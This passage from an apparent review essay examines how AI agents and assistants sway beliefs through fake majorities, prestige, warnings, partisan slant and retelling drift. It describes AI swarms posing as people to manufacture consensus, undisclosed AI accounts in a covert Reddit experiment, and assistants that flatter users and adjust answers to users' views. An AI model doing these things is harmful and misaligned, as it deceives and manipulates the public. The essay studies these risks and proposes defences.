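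Only one group played at each mix, so the dip in the middle may partly reflect who happened to be in those groups. When the researchers repeated the eight-agent condition with a smaller model, similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53. They argue, plausibly, that the smaller model was too inconsistent to pull people in any direction, but the difference could also be due to chance variation between groups. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) used a stronger design, with eight groups at each of three mixes, but its players were choosing roads.

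After the tangram game, participants reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. On a five-point scale, they were 0.46 points less willing if they thought the partner was an AI, and 0.23 points more willing for each standard deviation closer the description was to the group's average. A description attributed to an AI therefore had to be about two standard deviations closer to the average to be rated as highly as one attributed to a person. In the group with 18 agents, people were instead 0.88 points more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to AI. They also agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did.

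Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that pressure to conform gradually overcomes resistance to AI. But the group with 18 agents included only six people. The game also paid players to match their partners, so copying the agents was the best way to earn money, and players never saw the whole group's answers. Someone who disliked a description may also have been more likely to guess that a machine had written it, which would make the resistance to AI look stronger than it was.

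### When several chatbots agree

People have no stake in what a group calls a tangram, but they may have one in a question of fact or value. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 British and American participants discuss one question of each kind with three chatbots, over four rounds per question. For some participants, all three chatbots disagreed with them throughout. For others, one disagreed and two agreed. In a third condition, the two that agreed at first switched sides, one in the third round and the other in the fourth, so that opposition seemed to spread.

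On the factual question, people changed their answers fastest and most when all three chatbots opposed them, and least when only one did. Changes on the question of value were smaller and less consistent. These results include any change, even movement away from the chatbots. When Lee and Lee accounted for direction, the difference between facing a constant majority and a spreading one was not quite statistically significant.

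Some participants moved away from the chatbots' position and held their original view more firmly. They said the chatbots seemed to be working together because their replies were repetitive or scripted. When two chatbots agreed with a participant and one did not, some participants dismissed the supporters as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously.

Three opposing chatbots also make more arguments than one, and the earlier experiments found that more claims go with more persuasion. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of more agents from that of more arguments by giving 94 participants the same arguments on social issues from one, three or five agents. Three agents shifted opinions more than one did, and people felt more pressure to agree with them, so the number of agents had its own effect. Five agents did no better than three,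 and more people in the five-agent group moved away from the agents' position. With about thirty people in each group, the comparison between three and five is only suggestive.

If people treat agreement as evidence, it should influence them most on questions that have a right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to predict facts about strangers from short profiles: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. Each participant judged 50 cases, first alone and then after advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Every adviser was right 70% of the time. The table shows how often people who first disagreed with the majority of the panel switched to its answer.

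| Advisers in agreement | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 of 3 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 of 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 of 5 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When one of five advisers dissented, participants switched their answers much less often on the reoffending and dating questions. They also switched less on income, but that drop could be due to chance. Following a unanimous panel was usually sensible, since such panels were right more often. But when all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, participants who had been right kept their answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when the advisers were split.

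The researchers did not assign agreement at random, however, so people may have been easier to persuade about the profiles on which the advisers agreed. Giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone did not clearly change how much people relied on them. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that because AIs are easy to copy, someone could use many of them to create an "artificial majority".

An agent can also influence people by appearing to change its mind. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), one AI urged 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. Three-quarters of them had a second AI, Yuu, as a fellow listener. Yuu began as a skeptic and either accepted the advice in the third of five turns or never did. People's acceptance of the advice rose sharply in the turn when Yuu accepted it.

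This looks like conformity, but the comparison with participants who had no companion gives weaker support for it. Participants who chatted with Yuu and then saw it persuaded changed their attitudes by 0.27 points more on a five-point scale than those with no companion, which could be chance. Those who saw Yuu persuaded without chatting with it first changed by 0.16 points less than those with no companion. The clearer result was that a Yuu who stayed skeptical reduced attitude change by 0.36 points, more than a persuaded Yuu increased it.

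### How large must a committed minority be?

In the chatbot experiments, agents tried to persuade one person at a time. To change a whole group, they would also have to influence what its human members tell each other. Centola, Becker and colleagues studied this with people instead of machines in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Players met in random pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, gaining money if they matched and losing it if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced a few people who always used a different one.

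In the five groups where this committed minority made up 21% or less, only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the other five, where the minority made up between 25% and 31%, most of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, one extra person in the minority changed the outcome.

A sharp threshold can arise even though no player knows how popular each name is. In the researchers' model, players use whichever name has been more common among their recent partners. The model fitted people's choices best when players remembered about twelve partners. If 15% of the group is committed to the new name and everyone else uses the old one, the chance that at least seven of a player's last twelve partners used the new name is about 1 in 1,500. If 25% is committed, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for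 everyone else, so a few early switches can lead the rest to switch.

The same game gives very different thresholds when language models play it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, let groups of 24 or 48 copies of a model agree on a letter of the alphabet and then added agents committed to another. The minority needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and which letter was already in use. One group abandoned its convention with no committed agents at all. Models that showed no preference between two letters at the start came to favor one as they played, and that letter was much harder to dislodge.

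The subject also matters when agents choose between opinions instead of letters. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that a large enough initial imbalance could lead a group of agents to support an opinion it would have rejected if it had started evenly split. This happened only with some models and some pairs of opinions. If content can change the threshold this much even when AI agents are choosing between letters, there is little reason to expect a single threshold for people choosing between political parties.

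### Why a political belief is different

Players in the naming game have no reason to prefer one name except that other people use it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members had preferences of their own, which gradually moved away from an established norm. Each person therefore had to weigh the benefit of breaking the norm against the disadvantage of being out of step with the others. A model based on that comparison correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the groups.

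The same comparison shows what happens to the 25%. Suppose that matching a partner is worth 1 and that keeping the old view is worth an extra *b*, because it fits a person's values or interests. If a share *q* of partners hold the new view, keeping the old one is worth (1 − *q*) + *b* and switching is worth *q*. A person gains by switching only when

*q* > (1 + *b*)/2

For a person to adopt the new view, more than half of their recent partners must hold it when *b* = 0, as in the naming game, and more than three-quarters when *b* = 0.5. Three-quarters is nine of the last twelve partners, so at least ten must hold it. If 25% of the group is committed, the chance of meeting that many is about 1 in 27,000, compared with 1 in 70 when *b* = 0. The committed minority would have to be about 48% of the group to bring the chance back to 1 in 70. If *b* is 1 or more, a person won't adopt the new view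 even if all twelve partners hold it.

Centola and colleagues found in simulations that a bias toward the established name raised the threshold only slightly. Attachment may therefore matter a great deal only when it is strong. They don't expect the 25% threshold to be universal. Ashery and colleagues collected real-world estimates ranging from 0.3% for some changes in language and social behavior to 40% for the treatment of women in corporate leadership.

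People can also use a name or repeat a slogan without believing anything new. In experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, when participants set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. A false majority might similarly change what people are willing to say in public long before it changed what they think. That could still matter, because other people judge what the majority thinks by what they hear.

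A campaign also can't be sure of reaching everyone. Players in the naming game had to interact with the committed minority in proportion to its size, but a person online can mute an account or leave. Political campaigns also face opponents with committed members of their own, which the minority in the naming game did not.

### The warning about swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known warning about false majorities. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, vary their wording while pursuing a shared goal, adapt to how people respond, and need little human supervision. Older bot networks were easier to spot because they mostly repeated the same messages.

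They argue that people base their opinions more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. If agents in many separate communities voice the same view, it will appear to have support across political lines. People may then give that apparent agreement more weight than it deserves and repeat the view themselves. A crowd's judgment is reliable only if its members judge independently, which accounts run by one operator don't do.

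Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and more likely where platforms reward engagement and make it hard to tell where a post came from. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the material posted by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues read this apparent counterexample as a sign of how costly and slow human operators are, limits that AI could remove. But cheaper writing would not by itself have spread those posts beyond the 1% who saw most of them. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), there was no clear evidence as of October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, though the technology they would need was advancing quickly.

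A swarm would have to avoid detection to succeed. The covert experiment on Reddit suggests that individual accounts can do so for a while. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the researchers told the forum's moderators about the AI accounts only after the experiment had ended. But those accounts were arguing with people who had asked for a debate. To look like a majority, a swarm's accounts must all support the same view, which gives investigators a pattern to look for.

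It would also need real readers who pay attention. The participants in the experiments on chatbots and advisers had to engage with each agent. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes a test closer to scrolling past comments. In that test, 391 people read three messages from peers on basic income, weight-loss drugs or penalty shootouts. Their views barely changed, and the small average shift was toward the middle.

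Finally, readers would have to believe the accounts belong to people like themselves. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people take a simple visual test after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer, and the participants gave that answer too about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 version in which public conformity was 58% when the others belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when they belonged to another. On a political question, agreement among strangers may therefore have very little effect, or may lead readers to associate the view with the other side.

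In Asch's experiments, a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, much as one dissenting adviser reduced switching. Experimenters can arrange unanimity in a laboratory, but on an open platform real people will usually object, and a swarm can't make them agree. A swarm could come closer to unanimity in a small community, on a subject so obscure that nobody there has a view, or by harassing dissenters until they stop posting. Schroeder and colleagues list harassment among the harms they expect.

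### Detection and disclosure

Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for accounts that coordinate to an unlikely degree, which doesn't require anyone to decide which posts are true. But real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and operators of AI agents will learn to imitate those movements.

Even an accurate detector would flag many real people as machines. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of a platform's million accounts are machines, and that its detector catches 90% of the machines and wrongly flags 2% of the people. It would flag 9,000 machines and 19,800 people, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to disclose promptly which accounts they have flagged, but with a way to correct mistakes. They also want outside audits, because platforms earn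 money from activity figures that fake accounts inflate.

Incomplete detection can still be useful. If a belief spreads only when enough AI agents promote it, as in the conformity model, removing half of them may be enough to stop it. Requiring proof that an account belongs to a person would remove more, but millions of people have no identity documents, dissidents may need to stay anonymous, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously and verifying them again from time to time, which would make hijacking harder.

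Labeling accounts as AI should help, because the tangram players were less willing to copy partners they thought were AI. It won't remove the effect, since people in the other experiments knew that the chatbots and advisers were AI and still gave weight to their agreement. A more useful label would show whether the accounts are independent of each other. Lee and Lee propose showing whether agents share sources or memory, and a platform could also tell readers that forty accounts appear to have one operator.

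Exposing a fake majority can also do harm. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may welcome being caught, because the discovery makes people doubt one another. Politicians could then dismiss real public opposition as the work of bots, and people who had learned to distrust online majorities would be more likely to believe them.

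## Do people defer to AI as they defer to prestigious people?

A popular AI assistant could change a population's beliefs if enough people consult it and trust its answers more than a friend's. It wouldn't need to look like many people, as a fake majority does. People already defer to some humans more than others, and the theory of prestige is an attempt to explain whom they choose.

### Why people follow the admired

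A young hunter can't easily tell who the best hunter in camp is, because hunting success depends a lot on luck. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that learners watch each other to decide whom to learn from. People who want to learn from a skilled hunter offer him help, respect and attention in return for his company. A newcomer can then start with whoever receives the most deference, without having to judge skill directly. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish this freely given deference from dominance, in which people submit out of fear.

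Deferring to prestigious people helps learners only if those people tend to be more skilled. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, found mixed evidence that they are. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, hunters with better reputations shot more accurately, could draw stronger bows and knew more animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. But in a study of the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, people named by villagers as important for their personal qualities knew no more than others about medicinal plants. Good Tsimane hunters still earn respect, but schooling and fluent Spanish now bring more influence in village meetings.

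In one experiment, adults designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long other players had spent looking at each of four rival designs. They were more likely to copy designs that others had looked at for longer. When the game later showed the designs' scores too, players relied on viewing times about as much as on scores, although viewing times were unrelated to success.

Other results suggest that prestige in one domain may not carry over to another. Children aged three and four copied the preferences of an adult whom bystanders had been watching. But children who had seen that adult choose only foods, for example, followed the adult's taste in food and not in objects. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, found support for the theory's main predictions in an online task. Acerbi draws on their work to argue that people weigh prestige by its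 relevance.

A message's content can also matter more than its source. Acerbi and Jamshid Tehrani showed people quotations attributed to famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh, or to invented ones, such as Winston Perkins. The famous names made no detectable difference to how much people liked the quotations. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that prestige matters more when a task is difficult and the result is important to the learner. Few people can judge a claim about vaccine safety for themselves the way they can decide whether they like a quotation. In one study, messages against vaccination seemed especially influential when they came from doctors.

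### What an assistant offers instead of a reputation

Jiménez and Mesoudi divide prestige cues into two kinds. First-order cues are features of the person, such as age, job title or confidence. Second-order cues are the ways other people treat that person, and they are harder to fake.

Chatbots show many first-order cues. They write fluently on almost any subject and can sound confident even when they are wrong. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also moved people toward the AI's position, but persuaded fewer to switch sides. Detail therefore seems to help more than certainty, which fits the evidence that chatbots persuade by making many claims.

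An assistant's closest equivalent to a second-order cue is wide use, but using something isn't the same as deferring to it. Deference is informative because it takes time and effort, whereas a chatbot is always available and takes little of either to use. Henrich and Gil-White also expected learners to flatter the people they wanted to learn from, but chatbots often flatter their users.

People may also trust an assistant for reasons other than prestige. Someone who has checked a chatbot's answers for a year and found them right is relying on its record, whereas someone who trusts it because their colleagues do is responding to its prestige. Trust based on a record should fall when the answers turn out wrong, and it gives little reason to accept answers on subjects nobody has checked. Trust based on other people's trust can reinforce itself, since each new follower makes the source look better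 to the next. Egozi and Ram make a similar distinction in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, where they model prestige as a combination of two biases, one toward people who seem successful and one toward people who are already influential.

To separate the two, an experimenter could truthfully tell some participants that most of their colleagues rely on an AI assistant, then test whether they accept more of its answers than participants who don't know this. Most research on AI as a source has instead varied whether people think they are talking to an AI or whether they think it is biased.

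### The same chatbot under different labels

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o talk with 955 participants and argue against a doubtful belief each of them held. They told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief fell by 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by 5 for other poorly supported beliefs, and the label made no detectable difference. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in words that showed they thought it was a person, while 21% suspected an AI.

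People argued back less and changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to an AI, in experiments that Tomaino (2026) ran with S. Jung and describes in *From People to Prompts*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They were told that their partner was either a chatbot or another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as hard to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. On this account, people give way to a chatbot because arguing with it seems pointless, not because they admire it.

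Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was an AI. British and American adults with negative views of the Covid-19 vaccine talked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about a Covid conspiracy theory they believed. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew their partner was an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

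That difference may be an overestimate, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in the group. If those 87 changed their minds as much as the people who knew they were talking to an AI, including them would reduce the difference from about 6 points to 4.

| Experiment | Subject | Who the "human" was | Result of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
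| Tomaino | Everyday opinions | Another participant | More persuasion |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs | An "expert" | No detectable difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Covid conspiracy theories | A student, journalist or trainee | About half as much persuasion |

The studies may disagree partly because they compared AI with different kinds of people. An AI might have more authority than a fellow participant and about as much as an expert. But that can't explain the Covid result, since a student should have less authority than an expert. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on questions about their own health, and that they have become warier of it generally since the earlier experiment. Their participants also rated the supposed humans as more neutral than the AI, but they did so after the conversation, so those who found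 the arguments convincing may have judged their partner more kindly.

In both conspiracy experiments, the chatbot reduced belief under every label. Who people think is speaking can change the size of the effect, but much of the effect seems to come from the arguments, as we would expect from the quotation experiment.

### What warnings do

If people discount biased sources, telling them that a chatbot favors the other party should make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

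Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. In the strongest version of the warning, they also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to the other party. On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest one, which means the strongest warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34% abandoned it without a warning and 22% with one.

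The participants who saw the strongest warning also wrote and argued more. This fits Tomaino's explanation that people who argue less change their minds more. But neither team randomly assigned people to argue or hold back, so arguing may be a sign of resistance rather than its cause. In the Covid experiment, people did not report clearly different amounts of counterarguing under the two labels, even though the labels changed how far they were persuaded.

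A warning that doesn't mention political parties may be more effective. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this brief warning cut the change in belief by 48% (margin of error: 37% to 60%). Unlike the partisan warnings, it did not significantly reduce broader trust in generative AI.

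Longer training can help too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* by Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), a 15-minute tutorial made people less susceptible to AI persuasion. During the tutorial, they played the part of a language model being trained. Neither lower trust nor people's own ratings of their AI knowledge explained the improvement, so it isn't clear what the tutorial taught them.

These defenses may weaken good arguments along with bad ones. In the economics experiment, the chatbot was correcting misconceptions, so people who were warned kept more of them. A warning is most useful if it makes people check a chatbot's claims rather than believe all of them less.

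### Assistants acquire party reputations

Politicians are already issuing partisan warnings about AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Trump has called AI "woke" and signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while a "QuitGPT" movement has formed among left-wing organizers. In their experiment, most people who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them.

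There is some basis for the impression that AI models lean liberal. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people judged AI responses to 200 prompts taken from Reddit users. By default, every model except Grok received more approval on average from liberals than from conservatives. On a few issues, though, most of the models leaned conservative.

The companies' models also differ in how one-sided they are. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43% and presented both sides in the other 57%. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in AI models, and that many models can be prompted to take a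 more neutral stance that more users trust.

Some companies sell chatbots as a political alternative. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots and found that newer ones on conservative social media sites are dividing the market, although they perform unevenly. Of the seven, only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

### One teacher for millions of people

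In one-to-many transmission, a single source teaches many people directly, as a teacher does with a class. A few AI assistants could do this for whole countries if they answer most people's questions.

Suppose opinion on a policy runs from 0 to 100. The public's average is 40, and everyone uses one assistant whose answers consistently reflect a position of 60. Each month, people take a share *w* of what they learn about the policy from the assistant and the rest from each other. Learning from each other leaves the average unchanged, so if this month's average is *x*, next month's is

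*x*′ = (1 − *w*)*x* + 60*w*

The gap between the public's opinion and the assistant's is therefore multiplied by 1 − *w* each month. If *w* is 2%, the gap halves in about 34 months (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5), which brings average opinion to 50. After five years it reaches 54. The arithmetic is the same as for machine voices among random copiers, except that here people seek out the machine themselves.

The 2% is invented, but the stealth persuasion experiment gives a rough idea of scale. Its assistant moved attitudes by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in eight weeks, though the true effect could be zero. If users started two points from the position it argued for, it closed about 2.5% of the gap in two months, which would make *w* a little over 1%.

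The pull of people's old views also limits how far a steady teacher can move them. Suppose people's values and experience pull them back toward 40 with a weight of *k* each month. Opinion then closes only a fraction *w*/(*w* + *k*) of the gap between 40 and the teacher's view before it stops moving. With *w* at 2% and *k* at 6%, it stops at 45. If *k* is 50%, which is about how fast the effect faded in the experiment on attitudes to social media, opinion moves by less than one point.

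That last figure may understate how long persuasion would last with an assistant everyone uses. Participants in the social media experiment went back to friends who had never heard its arguments. They may have changed back because those friends disagreed with them, which would be less likely if their friends used the same assistant. But a shared assistant would make no difference if they changed back because of their own values. The trials on persistence can't separate these explanations.

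### Rivals, sorting and distrust

A second assistant can cancel the first one's effect on average opinion. If the average starts at 40, and people take 1% of their learning from an assistant whose position is 60 and 1% from another whose position is 20, the average stays at 40. This only works if the assistants disagree, because several companies whose models share a slant would have much the same effect as one company.

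If people choose assistants that match their politics, the public may split instead. Suppose half the public uses only the assistant at 60 and half uses only the one at 20, with *w* at 2% in both groups. If the groups never learn from each other, they end up 40 points apart. If each also takes a share *m* of its learning from the other group, the final distance between them is

40*w*/(*w* + 2*m*)

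With *m* at 1%, the groups settle at 50 and 30. With *m* at 5%, they settle at about 43 and 37, so even a modest amount of conversation between the groups prevents most of the split. The national average stays at 40 throughout, so a poll that reported only the average would show no change.

Assistants may diverge politically if companies train them on user feedback. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), researchers trained pairs of models on artificial feedback that reflected mostly Democratic or mostly Republican preferences. The paired models came to differ on 12% to 41% of new survey questions that sharply divide the parties, always in the expected political direction. Pooling feedback from both groups suppressed the divergence. In a simulation, models attracted politically different audiences, learned from them, and diverged further.

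Feedback can also pull a single assistant toward its users' views. If the assistant and its users each move toward the other by the same fraction of the gap every month, they meet at 50 instead of 60. If the assistant moves three times as fast as its users, they meet at 45. Assistants also tend to adapt their answers to the views a user seems to hold. An assistant that does this consistently tells people with different politics different things, so it doesn't act as a single teacher.

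Distrust slows the process by reducing *w*. If the general warning about AI persuasion kept *w* 48% lower, the gap would take about 66 months to halve instead of 34. With the partisan warning's 28% reduction, it would take about 48 months. These figures assume that a warning keeps working for years, but DiGiuseppe and Robison gave theirs just before a single conversation.

Distrust could have a larger effect by changing which assistant people use. Someone who reads that ChatGPT favors the other party may keep using it and argue more, as the participants in the economics experiment did. Outside an experiment, they can also switch to an assistant that agrees with them, which leaves them no reason to argue.

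## Do retold messages drift back to familiar forms?

The models of conformity and of a shared assistant leave out how people change a message when they pass it on. Someone who has discussed a new tax with a chatbot for ten minutes might summarize it for a friend in two sentences, keeping whatever was striking and rewording the rest. If most people change a message in the same direction, the version that spreads may differ from the one a campaign sent out, no matter how many people heard the original.

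### Rebuilding ideas

According to the theory of cultural attraction that Dan Sperber set out in 1996, people draw on their background knowledge and interests when they rebuild an idea in retelling it. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student taking notes. If the lecturer misspells a word, the student will probably spell it correctly rather than copy the mistake.

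Sperber used the term "attractor" for the form around which versions of a story cluster. In some versions of Little Red Riding Hood the villain is a fox or a bear, yet people still recognize the tale. *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, 2018) compares an attractor to life expectancy, which summarizes many lives but doesn't cause anyone to die. Versions cluster because something makes people tend to change the story in the same direction, and the causes can be psychological or environmental.

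Color words show the difference between psychological and environmental causes. Children learn what "red" means from the samples adults point out, but people everywhere settle on much the same typical red for a psychological reason: human color vision makes some shades stand out. No shade of indigo stands out in the same way, and people's ideas of it vary more, unless there is an environmental cause, such as often seeing indigo-dyed cloth.

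Writing is another environmental cause, because it preserves stories that are too hard to remember. An AI assistant that summarizes news or drafts posts is also an environmental cause. Nobody can quickly change how human memory works, but a company can change how millions of retellings turn out by updating its assistant.

Researchers measure the psychological causes with transmission chains, which work like the telephone game. One person reads a story and rewrites it from memory, then the next person does the same with that version. *From Storytelling to Facebook* used 360 chains of three people each to compare stories that differed in a single detail, such as whether a hospital outbreak probably came from contaminated feces. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, many chain experiments have found that negative information survives better than positive information,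 and that information about social life survives better than other kinds. Details that fit a stereotype also outlast details that don't.

### A story with two versions

Suppose that two versions of a story about the town's new tax are going round. In version A, the money will repair the water pipes. In version B, it will go to the mayor's friends. B is negative and concerns people's dealings with each other, so the chain experiments suggest that retellers will slip from A to B more often than from B to A. Say that a person who hears A passes on B with probability 0.3, and a person who hears B passes on A with probability 0.1. If a share *p* of tellings are version A, the share after one more retelling is

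*p*′ = 0.7*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.6*p*

The share stops changing when as many tellings turn from A to B as from B to A. This happens at *p* = 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Each retelling multiplies the share's distance from 25% by 0.6.

If a campaign uses chatbots to lift A to 60%, 35 points above the resting point, and then stops, the surplus shrinks to 35 × 0.6⁵, or about 2.7 points, after five retellings. Even if the campaign had lifted A to 100%, A would be down to 31% after five retellings. Any share above 25% falls back toward 25% because the retellers turn more A into B than B into A. In the conformist town, by contrast, a majority won by a campaign would keep growing after the campaign stopped.

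Suppose instead there is no campaign, but everyone starts asking an AI assistant to write up the story before passing it on. The assistant keeps more of the detail about the pipes, so the chance that A turns into B falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The resting point moves to 0.1/0.3, or 33%.

| Retellings | A campaign lifts version A to 60% and stops | No campaign, AI assistant in every retelling |
|---|---|---|
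| 0 | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 46.0% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 37.6% | 29.3% |
| 3 | 32.6% | 30.5% |
| 4 | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Eventually | 25.0% | 33.3% |

By the fourth retelling, the assistant has raised version A's share more than the campaign has, although it wasn't trying to persuade anyone. A campaign could also hold A at 33%, but only by supplying about 8% of all the tellings people hear. A would fall back to 25% once the campaign stopped, so a lasting change in the town's story requires a change in how people retell it.

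The assistant's effect depends on the share of retellings it handles. The resting point is 28.6% if people use it for half of their retellings and 25.6% if they use it for a tenth.

People can also forward a link or a screenshot instead of retelling a message. Such exact copying makes a campaign's effect last longer without changing the resting point. If half of all tellings were exact copies, both probabilities would halve, to 0.15 and 0.05. The resting point would still be 25%, but 11.5 points of the campaign's surplus would remain after five steps instead of 2.7.

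Claidière and colleagues use similar arithmetic, also with invented rates, for the pronunciation of "data" after English borrowed the word from Latin. In their example, people who hear the Latin-sounding version often switch to the English-sounding one, and the reverse is rare. The English-sounding version starts at 0.1% of utterances and settles at 86%.

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which large groups invented categories for unfamiliar things. Weak individual preferences were enough to predict which categories the groups would settle on, even though their members thought quite differently from one another.

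The tax example leaves out some things that would help version A. People who hear the story from several neighbors can compare the versions, and a resident who has seen the pipes being repaired will not easily believe that the mayor's friends have the money. If enough people check, B is more likely to turn back into A, and the resting point rises.

### What language models change when they rewrite

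In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield tested a language model with the kind of chain experiments psychologists had run on people. The model showed many of the same biases, including a tendency to keep negative, social and stereotypical details. Because such models learn from human writing, this suggests that the biases also operate outside the laboratory.

A model that leaves out the same details as people may still retell stories differently. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* measured both what retellers kept and what they invented, and found that people invented more than ChatGPT. The emotional tone of the stories stayed fairly stable, and the researchers suggest that both people and ChatGPT keep negative details but add new material that balances them.

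The most thorough early study, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), used much longer chains. It ran 1,800 chains in which a model rewrote a text 50 times, each time working from the previous version. It used six models and 20 starting texts, and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. After each step, software measured the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was).

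To find the resting points, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its starting score. If the line has intercept *I* and slope *s*, the score stops changing at *I*/(1 − *s*). For the tax story, *I* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.6, which again gives 25%. They call 1 − *s* the strength of the attractor, because the starting text matters less when the line is flatter.

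Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell quickly to nearly zero. Attractors were weakest when models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning and strongest when they could continue it as they liked. Someone who asks an assistant to "make this shorter" will therefore probably get something closer to the original than someone who asks for "a post about this".

The first rewrite did not reliably predict the fiftieth. In one comparison, a Mistral model produced less toxic text than a small Llama model after one rewrite, but after nine, the Llama model's text was much less toxic than the Mistral model's. Developers usually test a single reply, so they could miss a tendency that shows only after several rewrites.

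The fall in toxicity is compatible with the bias toward negative details, because a message can convey bad news without being rude. For example, an AI retelling could keep the claim that a mayor is corrupt and drop the swearing. That might make the accusation more acceptable to people who dislike angry posts, but it might also slow the accusation's spread on platforms that reward outrage.

Those models are now old, but newer work also finds convergence. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that when models repeatedly revise scientific abstracts, the text soon settles, and further rounds change the wording only slightly. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes a study by Hintze and colleagues in which one AI system drew a picture from a description, another described the picture, and the cycle repeated. Across 700 separate runs, the pictures ended up as one of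 12 common motifs.

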